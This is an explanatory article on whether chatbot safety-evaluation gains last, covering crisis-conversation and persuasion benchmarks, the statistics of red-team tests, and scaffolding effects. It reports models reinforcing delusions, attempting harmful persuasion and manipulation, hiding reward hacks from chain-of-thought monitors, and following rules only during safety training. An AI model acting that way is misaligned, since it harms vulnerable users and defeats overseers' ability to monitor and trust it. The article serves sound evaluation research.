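# Do the safety gains measured in chatbot evaluations last when conditions change?

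## What do chatbot safety evaluations measure, and what gains have they shown?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini uses a large language model to write its answers. A developer first trains this program to predict text, then trains it further to follow requests and refuse some of them. The model can do harm, for example by explaining how to commit a crime or encouraging someone who is thinking about suicide. Developers and outside researchers use *safety evaluations* to try to measure how often this happens. These tests present a model with set situations and score how often its behaviour is harmful or acceptable.

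Newer models score better than older ones on many of these tests, though not all. A *safety gain* is an improvement of this kind from one model or version to a later one. But every test fixes some conditions, such as how long the conversation runs and who plays the user, and people use the chatbot under other conditions. The *durability* of a safety gain is how much of it remains when conditions change. A large gain can be fragile, so the size of a gain is a poor guide to its durability.

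### How an evaluation runs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot will help people stalk a former partner. She writes 200 requests for that kind of help and sends each one to the model. A judge then checks each reply against a rubric that defines what counts as harmful. The judge may be a person or, much more cheaply, another language model. If the judge marks 30 replies as harmful, the model's rate of harmful replies is 15%. A year later, the researcher sends the same requests to the next model, gets a rate of 4%, and reports a gain of 11 percentage points.

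One standard measure is the *refusal rate*, the share of requests that the model declines. When the tester plays an adversary, for instance by presenting the request as fiction, evaluators usually report the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that succeed under a given test procedure. The procedure affects the rate because an attacker who may try a hundred times will generally do better than one who may try once.

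A *single-turn* test consists of one message and one reply. In a *multi-turn* test, the conversation continues, and the earlier messages become part of the model's *context*, which is all the text it can draw on when it replies. A clinician or other expert sometimes plays the user in these longer tests, but more often a second language model does, with instructions to behave like a particular person.

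### The layers around the model

The model is only one of the things that stand between a user and harm. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to prevent harm from a model, and a commercial chatbot typically has several:

- Safety training changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare pairs of replies and the developer trains the model towards the ones they preferred.
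- System instructions are text that the company places ahead of every conversation, out of the user's sight, to tell the model what role to play and which subjects to avoid.
- Filters are separate programs that check a message before it reaches the model, or a reply before it reaches the user, and can block either.
- Monitoring happens afterwards, when staff or software look through past conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal.
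- Account enforcement means warning, restricting or banning a user.
- Referral to people covers anything that hands the matter to a human being, from a banner with a crisis line's number to a review by the company's own staff.

A chatbot's *safety architecture* is all of these and the ways they depend on one another. For example, a company can only ban an abuser its monitoring has detected, and a crisis banner only appears if some program has detected the crisis.

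Most evaluations test only a small part of a deployed chatbot system. A tester who sends 200 prompts in an afternoon learns about the safety training and any filters running on that connection, but almost nothing about monitoring or bans, which work on accounts over days or weeks. Leaving out these safeguards can make a chatbot look more dangerous than it is. A test can also make a chatbot look safer than it is by leaving out software that makes the model behave worse.

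### Behaviour as a function of three things

A group at Oxford has put this dependence into a formula. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, a position paper of May 2026, write

B = f(M, S, C)

where B is the behaviour of the chatbot as people actually use it and M is the model, meaning the numerical weights that training has produced. S is the scaffolding. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that divides up tasks, calls tools or combines several model replies, and the Oxford group also counts the instructions, the memory and the user interface under S. C is the context of use: who the users are, what they are doing, and who oversees it. (This is a different thing from the context in the sense of text that the model can draw on.)

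They give the example of two hospitals that use the same model to advise on medicines. Hospital A passes each question to the model and returns the first reply. Hospital B adds a scaffold that makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medication and allergies before it recommends anything. When somebody asks about a drug interaction, the model at Hospital A answers the question as asked, while the model at Hospital B waits until it has the missing facts. The weights are identical, so no test of the weights alone could tell the two hospitals apart. To get from a score for M to a claim about B, one has to hold S and C fixed or assume that they don't matter.

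This argument is logically hard to fault, but it leaves open how much S and C matter. Perhaps good safety training produces much the same behaviour in any scaffold. Vishwarupe and colleagues report one experiment on this question, using 180 transcripts from three leading models in four scaffolds, scored by people who did not know which scaffold each transcript came from. One scaffold included an instruction to help users check the model's answers. That instruction raised one model's score to the top of the scale and had no measurable effect on another's. The effect of S therefore depends on M, and a developer cannot test a scaffold with one model and assume it will have the same effect on the next. However, the experiment measured help with checking, so it does not establish that refusals of dangerous requests are equally sensitive to the scaffold.

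The same authors sort evidence into four levels:

- Model-level evidence concerns what training has put into the weights.
- Response-level evidence concerns the replies a model gives to fixed inputs.
- Interaction-level evidence concerns how a model takes part in a longer exchange: whether it asks about what is missing, remembers what the user said and repairs misunderstandings. Here the scaffolding begins to vary.
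- Deployment-level evidence concerns the whole system in its place of work, with real users, policies and oversight, so that the context of use varies as well.

One paper argues that a claim about safety or alignment (roughly, whether an AI system behaves as people intend) should rest on evidence from the same level as the claim. To find the level of existing evidence, two outside coders scored sixteen benchmarks, or standard tests, on eight aspects of interaction. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.87, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Most of the evidence was at the level of individual responses, and none of the benchmarks gave a model any credit for helping the user verify an answer. A multi-turn format alone does not ensure that a test covers the other aspects of interaction. MT-Bench, a well-known test with real follow-up questions, earned full marks for those but at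 most partial marks for every other aspect.

The benchmarks in the main audit mostly test truthfulness, obedience to instructions or whether people like the answers, so the audit is weak evidence about tests for dangerous behaviour. The four levels are still useful. The three sets of results below come mainly from staged conversations, which are better than isolated replies, and only one set involved looking at consumer apps.

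### Conversations with people in crisis

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies the behaviour of AI systems, published the broadest of the three on August 31, 2026. It generated more than 50,000 conversations, with over a million messages, between chatbots and 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. The chatbots ran on 77 variants of models that eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026. Automated judges scored each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven of the behaviours have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other seven are more exploratory.

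Recent models did much better than older ones. Transluce found that they almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide and were more likely to steer users towards human support. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Progress varies by developer, however. Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots* reports that models from Chinese developers did worse overall, reinforcing delusions more often and referring users to people less often. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* describes a separate study of delusional users, which researchers in New York and London posted in April 2026. GPT-5.2 and Claude also did comparatively well in that study, while xAI's Grok did badly.

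Chatbots can be more likely to refer users to help and still often fail to do so. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported in October on new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to point the user to any resources.

The remaining failures in Transluce's data tend to occur when the user presents their situation as a task. A recent model that would never explicitly encourage suicide may still help write a story about it, even when the details suggest that the story is about the user, or a farewell note to the family. Axios also reports, in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk*, that helpful and harmful content increasingly appear in the same reply, as when a model urges the user to seek support and then writes the note, which affects how the scores should be interpreted.

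The mixed reply is an improvement on older models, which more often produced the harmful part with no expression of concern. But a judge who looks for a crisis line's number will pass it, while a judge who looks for harmful content will fail it. If a developer trains its next model only to add the number, the first judge will report a large safety gain and the second will report none. Transluce scores these behaviours separately, so readers can tell whether a model has added the number or stopped producing harmful content. They couldn't tell this from a single mark of "safe" or "unsafe" for the whole reply.

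Transluce tested every model with the same simulated users, which makes the comparison between models fair but limits the results to the kinds of people Transluce thought to simulate. OpenAI and Anthropic had sent anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulations more lifelike, and human labelling served as a check on the judges. But Transluce designed many of the users as difficult edge cases, so the 2% to 36% range is not an estimate of the share of real conversations that go wrong.

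Another fixed condition, and a more troublesome one, is how testers reach the model. Transluce tested the older models through the API, the connection that AI developers provide for other people's software, because the consumer apps no longer include those models. The tests therefore left out any extra safeguards that the ChatGPT app once placed around GPT-4o. In the formula's terms, they compare an old M with a new M, both without most of the consumer app's S, so the improvement that users experienced may have been smaller or larger than the one measured.

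OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access so that it could compare their current models in the apps and through the API. Apart from banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer than the API. This makes the API results more credible as a guide to what consumers encounter today. It also suggests that, for these behaviours, the safeguards around the model add less protection than one would expect from a list of them. Anthropic told Axios that it has invested in expert-informed training and in classifiers that recognise signs of crisis and bring up support in real time. Those classifiers presumably trigger the banners.

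### Clinicians as users and judges

Language models used to simulate users and judge replies may miss the same signals as the models they are testing. A benchmark from May 2026 avoids this problem by using people. mpathic's press release, *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini—Avoid Harm* (2026), describes tests for suicide risk, eating disorders and misinformation. Licensed clinicians wrote the scenarios, and trained clinicians scored the replies on detecting a risk, interpreting it and responding well. More dangerous scenarios counted for more in the total.

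The suicide part consisted of 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by 50 licensed clinicians, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. The six major models tested generally avoided harmful replies and often recognised distress that the user had not stated outright. GeekWire reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score and that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was the most consistent at avoiding harm, although the evaluators noted that it was not always proactive enough. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when the signals were obvious and less well when they were early and subtle.

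All the models did worse in the conversations about eating disorders, apparently because the risk tends to look like dieting or self-discipline, which many people approve of. In one conversation, a user mentioned in passing that she had put a laxative in a smoothie, and the model congratulated her on it. GPT-5.2, which avoided harm best in the suicide conversations, was the most likely to give harmful or risky information in the eating disorder ones. Safety rankings for one kind of crisis evidently do not carry over to another, even when the same company's clinicians do the scoring.

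Strictly speaking, mpathic did not measure a safety gain. Its chief executive speaks of "clear progress", but the announcement ranks models without giving scores and does not compare any model with its own predecessor. The results show that the leading models at the time handled explicit suicide risk fairly well, which is consistent with the improvement Transluce reports but does not independently confirm it. mpathic discloses that it earns money from several of the labs whose models it may be testing, and says it applies the same standards to everyone.

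The fixed conditions differ from Transluce's. Human clinicians did the scoring, which avoids the systematic errors of an automated judge, but clinicians are expensive, and the evaluation covered only 300 conversations, compared with Transluce's 50,000. The role plays stopped after 10 to 15 turns, which is long for a test but short for someone who talks to a chatbot every night. mpathic's co-founder Danielle Schlosser told Axios that the quality of advice tends to fall as conversations go on. The evaluation also tested fixed versions of the models, but developers keep updating them, sometimes in ways that change how they handle a particular question.

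### Willingness to persuade

The mental-health tests concern people who come to a chatbot in trouble. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, August 2025), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, introduced a test for a different danger, that someone might use a chatbot to talk other people into something terrible. The test covers 600 topics in six categories, from plain facts and harmless opinions (cake is better than pie) through conspiracy theories to "non-controversially harmful" acts such as kidnapping for ransom. The model under test is instructed to persuade a second model, which plays a user with an initial opinion on the topic. A third model, which takes no part in the conversation, judges whether the messages contain an attempt at persuasion.

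The score counts a model's attempts to persuade, whether or not they succeed. Success is hard to measure because nobody can ethically try to recruit real people to terrorism to see whether it works, and a simulated user's change of mind is weak evidence that a real person would change theirs. The rate of attempts therefore shows how willing a model is to attempt persuasion, but not how persuasive it is.

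Six months later Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, ran the test on newer models. These are the rates at which models attempted persuasion on the clearly harmful topics:

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus: about 30% | Claude Opus 4.5: near zero |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: roughly 60–90% | GPT-5.1: near zero |
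| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 35% | Gemini 3 Pro: about 90% at its low reasoning setting |

The Anthropic and OpenAI results are about as clear as safety gains get, and they show that near-zero compliance rates are technically feasible. The gains are concentrated on the worst topics. On conspiracy theories and undermining human control, the new GPT and Claude models still complied with 80% to 85% of requests, down from nearly all for their predecessors.

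Google's improvement did not last. FAR.AI told Google what it had found in its August test, and soon afterward the latest version of Gemini 2.5 complied with requests to persuade on extreme topics more than 50 percentage points less often than earlier versions. Gemini 3 Pro then complied with almost all of them. Across a year of Gemini Pro releases, Kowal and colleagues found that the compliance rate rose and fell with no trend. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 3 Pro, whereas in the 2-series the Flash models had done worse than the Pro models. So an improvement can disappear with the next release even when the test conditions stay the same. In its own safety report, Google also found that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models. Google saw no evidence that it was more effective at manipulation, but the error bars were so wide that this offers little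 reassurance.

The test's history also shows why the choice of question matters. In August 2025, many of the leading models would readily urge somebody else to commit a crime when asked to, even though they refuse virtually every time a user asks directly for help with one. An evaluator who tested only direct requests would have concluded that the problem was solved.

FAR.AI measured the rates in the table under fixed conditions. The model had a standing instruction to persuade, the target was simulated, and the tester asked plainly and did not try to get around refusals. In a separate experiment in August 2025, Kowal and colleagues did attack the safeguards of an older model, GPT-4o, by training it further on harmful examples. The altered model almost never refused. In February they deleted two sentences from the instruction, one presenting the exercise as a research study and the other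 telling the model to persuade as if its life depended on it. Gemini 3 Pro's rate on the clearly harmful topics was still 75%, so the wording had not created the problem. They also changed the reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a question before it answers. Switching it from low to high reduced Gemini 3 Pro's rate from about 90% to about 25%, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about zero on either setting.

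The same change of setting left two developers' results unchanged but shifted the third's by about 65 percentage points, and nobody could have predicted from the original scores which developer's results would shift. Transluce's and mpathic's conversations did not continue for weeks, and the near-zero rates for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from a tester who stopped trying after a refusal. These results therefore don't show whether the gains would last through weeks of conversation or against someone determined to get past a refusal.

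## How much can a clean test result prove?

In FAR.AI's persuasion test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts on the clearly harmful topics, and Transluce found that recent models almost never encouraged suicide. Whether results like these show that a model is safe in ordinary use is partly a question of arithmetic. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works through it. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) An inference from a test to behaviour in use has to meet three conditions:

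- Enough trials. The sample must be large enough to tell a real difference in safety from luck.
- Representative inputs. The test messages must resemble the ones the chatbot will receive in use.
- Robustness beyond the test items. A good score must come from a general tendency to avoid harm, and not from having learned to pass this test.

Kaur compares chatbot evaluation with medicine. Regulators once took the absence of adverse events in small drug trials as evidence of safety, and the failures that followed included thalidomide. They responded by calculating how large a trial has to be to support a given claim, and evaluators can do the same for chatbot tests.

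### The weight of a clean run

Suppose a tester sends a model n prompts and gets no harmful replies. She wants to choose between two hypotheses: that the model's harm rate is at an elevated level, p_u, or at an acceptable level, p_s. If the model fails on each prompt with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. Dividing that chance under the first hypothesis by the chance under the second gives the likelihood ratio:

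Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

The tester multiplies the likelihood ratio Λ by her prior odds that the risk is elevated to get her updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate.

Kaur sets the acceptable rate at half the elevated one because 50% is the most common reduction claimed in safety reports. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 1% and the acceptable rate is 0.5%, a clean run on AdvBench gives a likelihood ratio of (0.99/0.995)^520, or about 0.073. A tester who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely should now put about 7% on the elevated rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is about 0.77 and her probability falls only from 50% to 44%, so the same clean result is almost no evidence against the elevated rate.

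The difference comes from how many failures she should have expected. At a harm rate of 1%, 520 prompts should produce about five failures, so getting none is surprising. At 0.1%, they should produce about half a failure, so she should expect a clean run under either hypothesis. For small rates, Λ is approximately e^(−n(p_u − p_s)), so the strength of the evidence depends on the difference in expected failures between the two hypotheses. A difference of about 0.7 failures halves the odds, and a difference of about 2.3 cuts them to a tenth.

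Kaur's figures show how quickly the required sample grows:

| Elevated harm rate | Factor by which 520 clean prompts cut the odds | Clean prompts needed for a factor of 2 | Clean prompts needed for a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 138 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 1.03 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 1.003 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Kaur assumes that an evaluator could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. With that many, a clean run halves the odds only if the elevated rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. A rate that low still matters for a popular product, because ten million conversations on a subject would produce about 140 harmful ones. Kaur doesn't claim that the rate for any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is below this threshold, because nobody has good measurements of those rates.

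The amount of evidence needed depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the chatbot is as likely to be unsafe as safe. She should then require a likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe of 0.01 or less, which takes 915 clean prompts at a failure rate of 1% but 92,097 at 0.01%.

A clean run also puts an upper bound on the harm rate, without the need to choose two hypotheses. With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound is roughly 3/n. For AdvBench, that is 0.57%, or one in 174. Transluce's 50,000 conversations covered 77 model variants, or about 650 conversations each if Transluce divided them evenly. Even a variant with no failures in those conversations could have a true failure rate of nearly 0.5% with the same simulated users, or about one in 200 crisis conversations.

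Showing that a model has become safer takes more data than showing that its failure rate is low, because both the old and new models' scores are uncertain. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%. With AdvBench, the chance would be 23%. Large gains are much easier to detect. The imaginary researcher who measured a fall from 15% to 4% with 200 stalking requests would have 95% intervals of roughly 10–21% and 2–8%, which do not overlap. If her next model scored 3%, it would have failed six times instead of eight, which is too small a difference to conclude anything from.

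### When one failure outweighs a clean run

People often assume that one bad reply tells us more than hundreds of good ones. For rare harms this is right. If a model fails exactly once in n prompts, the likelihood ratio is

(p_u / p_s) × [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^(n − 1)

When p_u is twice p_s, the failure doubles the odds of elevated risk, and the clean replies in the same run lower them. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a run with one failure multiplies the odds by 1.54, while a clean run lowers them by less than a quarter. The difference grows as the harm gets rarer. If p_u is one in 10,000 and p_s is half that, a run with one failure nearly doubles the odds, while a clean run lowers them by less than 3%.

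With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same formula gives about 0.15. One failure in 520 is therefore evidence for the *safer* hypothesis, because an elevated-risk model would fail about five times on average.

For a test of 520 prompts, a clean run and a single failure are equally strong evidence at an elevated failure rate of about 0.13%. Kaur correctly describes the clean run as the stronger evidence above that rate, but the claim is easy to misread. The two results point in opposite directions, with the clean run the stronger, only between about 0.13% and 0.27%. Above that range, a single failure no longer counts against the model, so there is no opposing evidence for the clean run to outweigh.

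All of this concerns how often a model fails, but for some dangers the question is whether it can produce the harmful output at all. If a tester gets usable instructions for a nerve agent and can reproduce the result, she has shown that the model can produce them. No number of refusals would show that it can't, because she might not have tried the request that works. Kaur warns against comparing the two kinds of evidence on one scale. On such a scale, a failure seems eighteen times as informative as a clean run, but only because the two results answer different questions.

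### Why a high attack success rate can be uninformative

Each attempt by a skilled attacker reveals more than a prompt from a fixed list, and the same mathematics shows why. Let q₁ be the chance that an attack procedure gets harmful output from an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it does so with an acceptably safe one. If the attack fails, the tester multiplies her odds that the model is unsafe by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

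If an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one failed attack cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. A passive test that unsafe models fail on 0.1% of prompts and safe models on 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. If the attack works on 90% of both, a failure is equally likely with either kind of model and provides no evidence. If it works on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failures together provide slightly less evidence than one failure in the first case. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations and do not describe any real attack.

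The attack success rate that evaluators usually publish corresponds at best to q₁, so a reader can't tell these three attacks apart. To measure q₁ properly, an evaluator needs a positive control, which is a reference model already known to be unsafe. Developers routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost never report how often their attacks succeed against them. Measuring q₀ is harder still because it requires a model that really is acceptable. If the model under test recognises the test and behaves differently, but the reference model does not, a clean result is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

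FAR.AI's persuasion results include a rough positive control. The instruction that almost never worked on GPT-5.1 usually worked on Gemini 3 Pro at its low reasoning setting. The procedure can therefore detect compliance, which makes the near-zero scores more credible.

### What breaks the assumption of independent trials

The calculations above treat prompts as independent. But benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version is likely to refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between replies within it. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. AdvBench's 520 prompts would then count as about 150, barely enough to halve the odds at a harm rate of 1%. Kaur treats this correction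 as a first approximation. Still, any positive correlation makes a clean run less informative, because it makes one more likely whatever the model's true harm rate.

Attacks that adapt need even more care. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again from scratch, preferably with a different attacker. Counting each message as a trial would make a failed attack look like much stronger evidence of safety than it is.

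Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports harmful responses by prompt. The company sampled five replies to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts on which the model gave a reply more harmful than a standard refusal. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. Users receive individual replies, however, and the card does not give the number of harmful replies among the 1,640 sampled, so the rate per reply is unclear.

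Replies to the same prompt vary because models normally choose their words partly at random. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes running identical prompts repeatedly with identical settings. In the calibration stage, which used a small Gemma model, about 5.5% of runs failed even at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove the randomness. The paper concludes that testing a prompt three times or fewer systematically understates the risk. That is too strong if the aim is to estimate the average risk over many prompts, since one reply to each prompt gives an unbiased estimate. The conclusion does hold for claims that a model handles a particular request safely, and for the risk from users who press "regenerate" until they get the answer they want.

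*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes using importance sampling to measure rare failures with fewer samples. The tester draws replies from an altered model that produces harmful text more readily. She then weights each reply by how likely the original model is to write it, relative to the altered one, and the weighted average estimates the original model's harm rate. Kaur's limit applies to counting failures in independent trials, so this method doesn't contradict it. Kaur names model-assisted methods as the development most likely to move that limit. But the tester needs the probabilities that both models assign to each reply, which outsiders often can't get for a commercial chatbot, and she still has to think of the prompts.

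*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, March 2025) reviewed how researchers were then testing models against attacks. The usual datasets had 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and some studies used as few as 40. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 42% to 58%, which is too wide to separate most competing methods. A large, independent sample would narrow that interval, but the score could still change if testers ran the test differently.

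Beyer and colleagues also ran one well-known automated attack against one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, while changing details that papers often leave out, such as the numerical precision of the weights and the template that marks where a message begins. The attack success rate ranged from 71% to 85% among reasonable set-ups with a system prompt, and dropped to 47% without one. A confidence interval calculated from any one of these runs would not account for that variation, even with a larger sample.

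### Where the test messages come from

Suppose a model gives no harmful responses to a hundred thousand independent test prompts. This shows that its harm rate is low for messages drawn from the same source as those prompts. If the model fails on a type of message that is rare in the test but common in real use, its harm rate in real use could be much higher. The extent to which a test result holds outside the test is its *external validity*, which depends on how the test relates to real use, and the test alone cannot establish that.

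Kaur compared two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as close to one another as to the real queries. This evidence is weaker than it may appear, because most people do not ask chatbots for help with crimes, so criminal requests should look unlike ordinary traffic. The relevant comparison is with messages from people who mean harm, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those.

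General-purpose chatbots pose a more basic problem than missing data. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that what a user types next depends on the model's last reply, the interface and the user's own choices. Always being able to write down a probability distribution over possible conversations is no reason to think future conversations will follow it. Changing the model also changes the inputs. If a new version asks more questions, users will tell it more, and if it refuses more often, some will rephrase or go elsewhere.

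A developer can sample test prompts from millions of past conversations, which are surely a better guide than prompts invented for a test, though outside evaluators rarely see them. But users had those conversations with an earlier model, and before anyone discovered newer ways around the safeguards. To rely on the logs, the developer has to argue that these differences don't matter for the harm in question. Mukundan and colleagues ask for that argument, and conclude that a benchmark average cannot serve as a guarantee where nobody can provide it.

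Test results are easier to rely on when a model is used in a bounded workflow. If a hospital uses a model only to summarise discharge notes, in one language, for its own doctors, last year's notes are a reasonable sample of next year's, and the hospital can check whether the notes have changed. Mukundan and colleagues propose that regulators require explicit boundaries on the task, population, language, interface, tools and model version, along with evidence that the tests match them. Even then, results from one hospital may not carry over to another. In one study they cite, a system for detecting pneumonia in X-rays performed differently across hospitals, and there was evidence that such models could exploit features specific to a hospital.

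Statistical guarantees are possible once someone specifies a distribution of prompts. *BEAVER* (2025) presents a method that bounds a model's risk on each prompt, then uses 300 independently drawn prompts to bound how much of the whole distribution is risky. The guarantee covers only the distribution the practitioner chose, so it does not apply to attackers' prompts that fall outside it.

A model that does well in tests can also fail in ordinary use, when no one is attacking it. Mukundan and colleagues describe an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which 1,298 participants worked through ten medical scenarios. The language models did well when tested alone, but participants who used them identified the relevant conditions less accurately than a control group using its usual resources. Some participants left out information the model needed, some models misread what they were given, and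 some participants didn't follow good advice. A test that supplies every relevant fact in the first message would not detect any of these failures.

### Passing the test without becoming safer

Even when a test uses enough trials and realistic messages, the model may have learned something narrower than its score suggests. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular wordings of a request from avoiding the underlying harm. She recommends that evaluators report how consistent a model is across rewordings and how much worse it does against unfamiliar attacks. Changes in question format raise a similar problem. Narrow learning is especially hard to notice when training acts on the same signal that the evaluator measures, as in a case Google documented in October 2026.

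Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for problems. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends this monitoring because a model that reasons in human language may reveal an intention to misbehave. The paper also warns that the ability to monitor models this way could be fragile and that development decisions might destroy it.

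Google did some of this damage accidentally, when a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts ended up applying to what a model wrote in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). These shortcuts are *reward hacks*, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the checks but doesn't solve the problem. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

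Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26%. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them silent, there would be 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent. An evaluator who only searched the reasoning for talk of hacking would report a safety gain even though hacking had increased. A model trained only to add a crisis line's number would mislead a judge in the same way.

Google analysed one small training run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. But the direct pressure on the text probably did reduce the mentions of hacking. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. Google cites the episode as a reason for not penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

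Other developers had considered applying such pressure on purpose. In March 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reported that a model reading another model's reasoning could be far better at catching reward hacks than one that saw only its actions and outputs. Adding the monitor to the training reward produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but OpenAI claimed this only for light optimisation. An improvement in the monitor's score becomes weaker evidence of better behaviour as a developer trains more against that monitor.

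*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) gives a general explanation based on incentives. In a simple version, breaking a safety rule earns a model an extra reward R, and a monitor catches the violation with probability d and imposes a penalty P. Breaking the rule increases the model's expected reward whenever R is greater than dP. Training can respond by making violations rarer or by making them harder to catch, which lowers d and makes violations more rewarding. The paper also argues that a model able to tell safety training apart from ordinary tasks can learn to follow the rules only during safety training. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how often training produces these behaviours in real models.

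A model's written reasoning may be dishonest even if training does not penalize that reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports experiments in which researchers trained open-source models with a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from drifting too far from its original outputs. The models still learned to hack, but their reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem.

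## Do scores hold when the question format or surrounding software changes?

Most published safety scores come from sending a model one question over a direct connection and scoring the reply. Companies often wrap the same model in additional software, called a scaffold, before anyone uses it. Many benchmarks also give the model a list of answers to pick from, which people seldom do when they use a chatbot. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) measured how much these two differences affect safety scores. Gringras pre-registered the study by filing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

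### One question, four set-ups

The main experiment put 2,617 questions to February 2026 versions of six models: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 3 Pro, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The questions came from four sources:

- BBQ tests for social bias. A short passage mentions two people, and the question invites a stereotype. Sometimes the passage contains the answer, and sometimes the right answer is that it doesn't say.
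- TruthfulQA asks about things that many people get wrong because of a common misconception.
- The sycophancy questions come from a user who states an opinion and then asks for the model's view. The model scores by not simply agreeing.
- XSTest and OR-Bench together contain 375 harmless requests, many of which look dangerous, and 125 harmful ones. The model should answer the first kind and refuse the second.

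The first three are multiple choice, so a program can read off the chosen letter. For the fourth, a language model judged the replies.

Each model answered each question directly and through three scaffolds. In *ReAct*, the model writes down a thought, calls a tool and reads the result, repeating this for up to five rounds. The only tools were a calculator, a notepad and a text search within the question, and the models used a tool in about a quarter of runs. In the *multi-agent* scaffold, the model drafts an answer, a second copy checks it for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the first copy may then revise it once. In *map-reduce*, the model splits the question into smaller ones. Separate calls to the model, known as workers, each answer one without seeing the rest, and a final call combines their answers.

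After exclusions, Gringras had 60,112 scored replies. The models gave the safe answer 75.9% of the time in direct use, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce. Gringras had decided in advance to treat differences under 2 percentage points as negligible, and ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold met that standard. Map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or one more failure for every 14 questions.

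The averages flatter the first two scaffolds, though. Here are the changes from direct use on each benchmark, rounded to whole percentage points:

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0 | −8 | −8 |
| TruthfulQA | +1 | +4 | −19 |
| Sycophancy | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5 | 0 | +7 |

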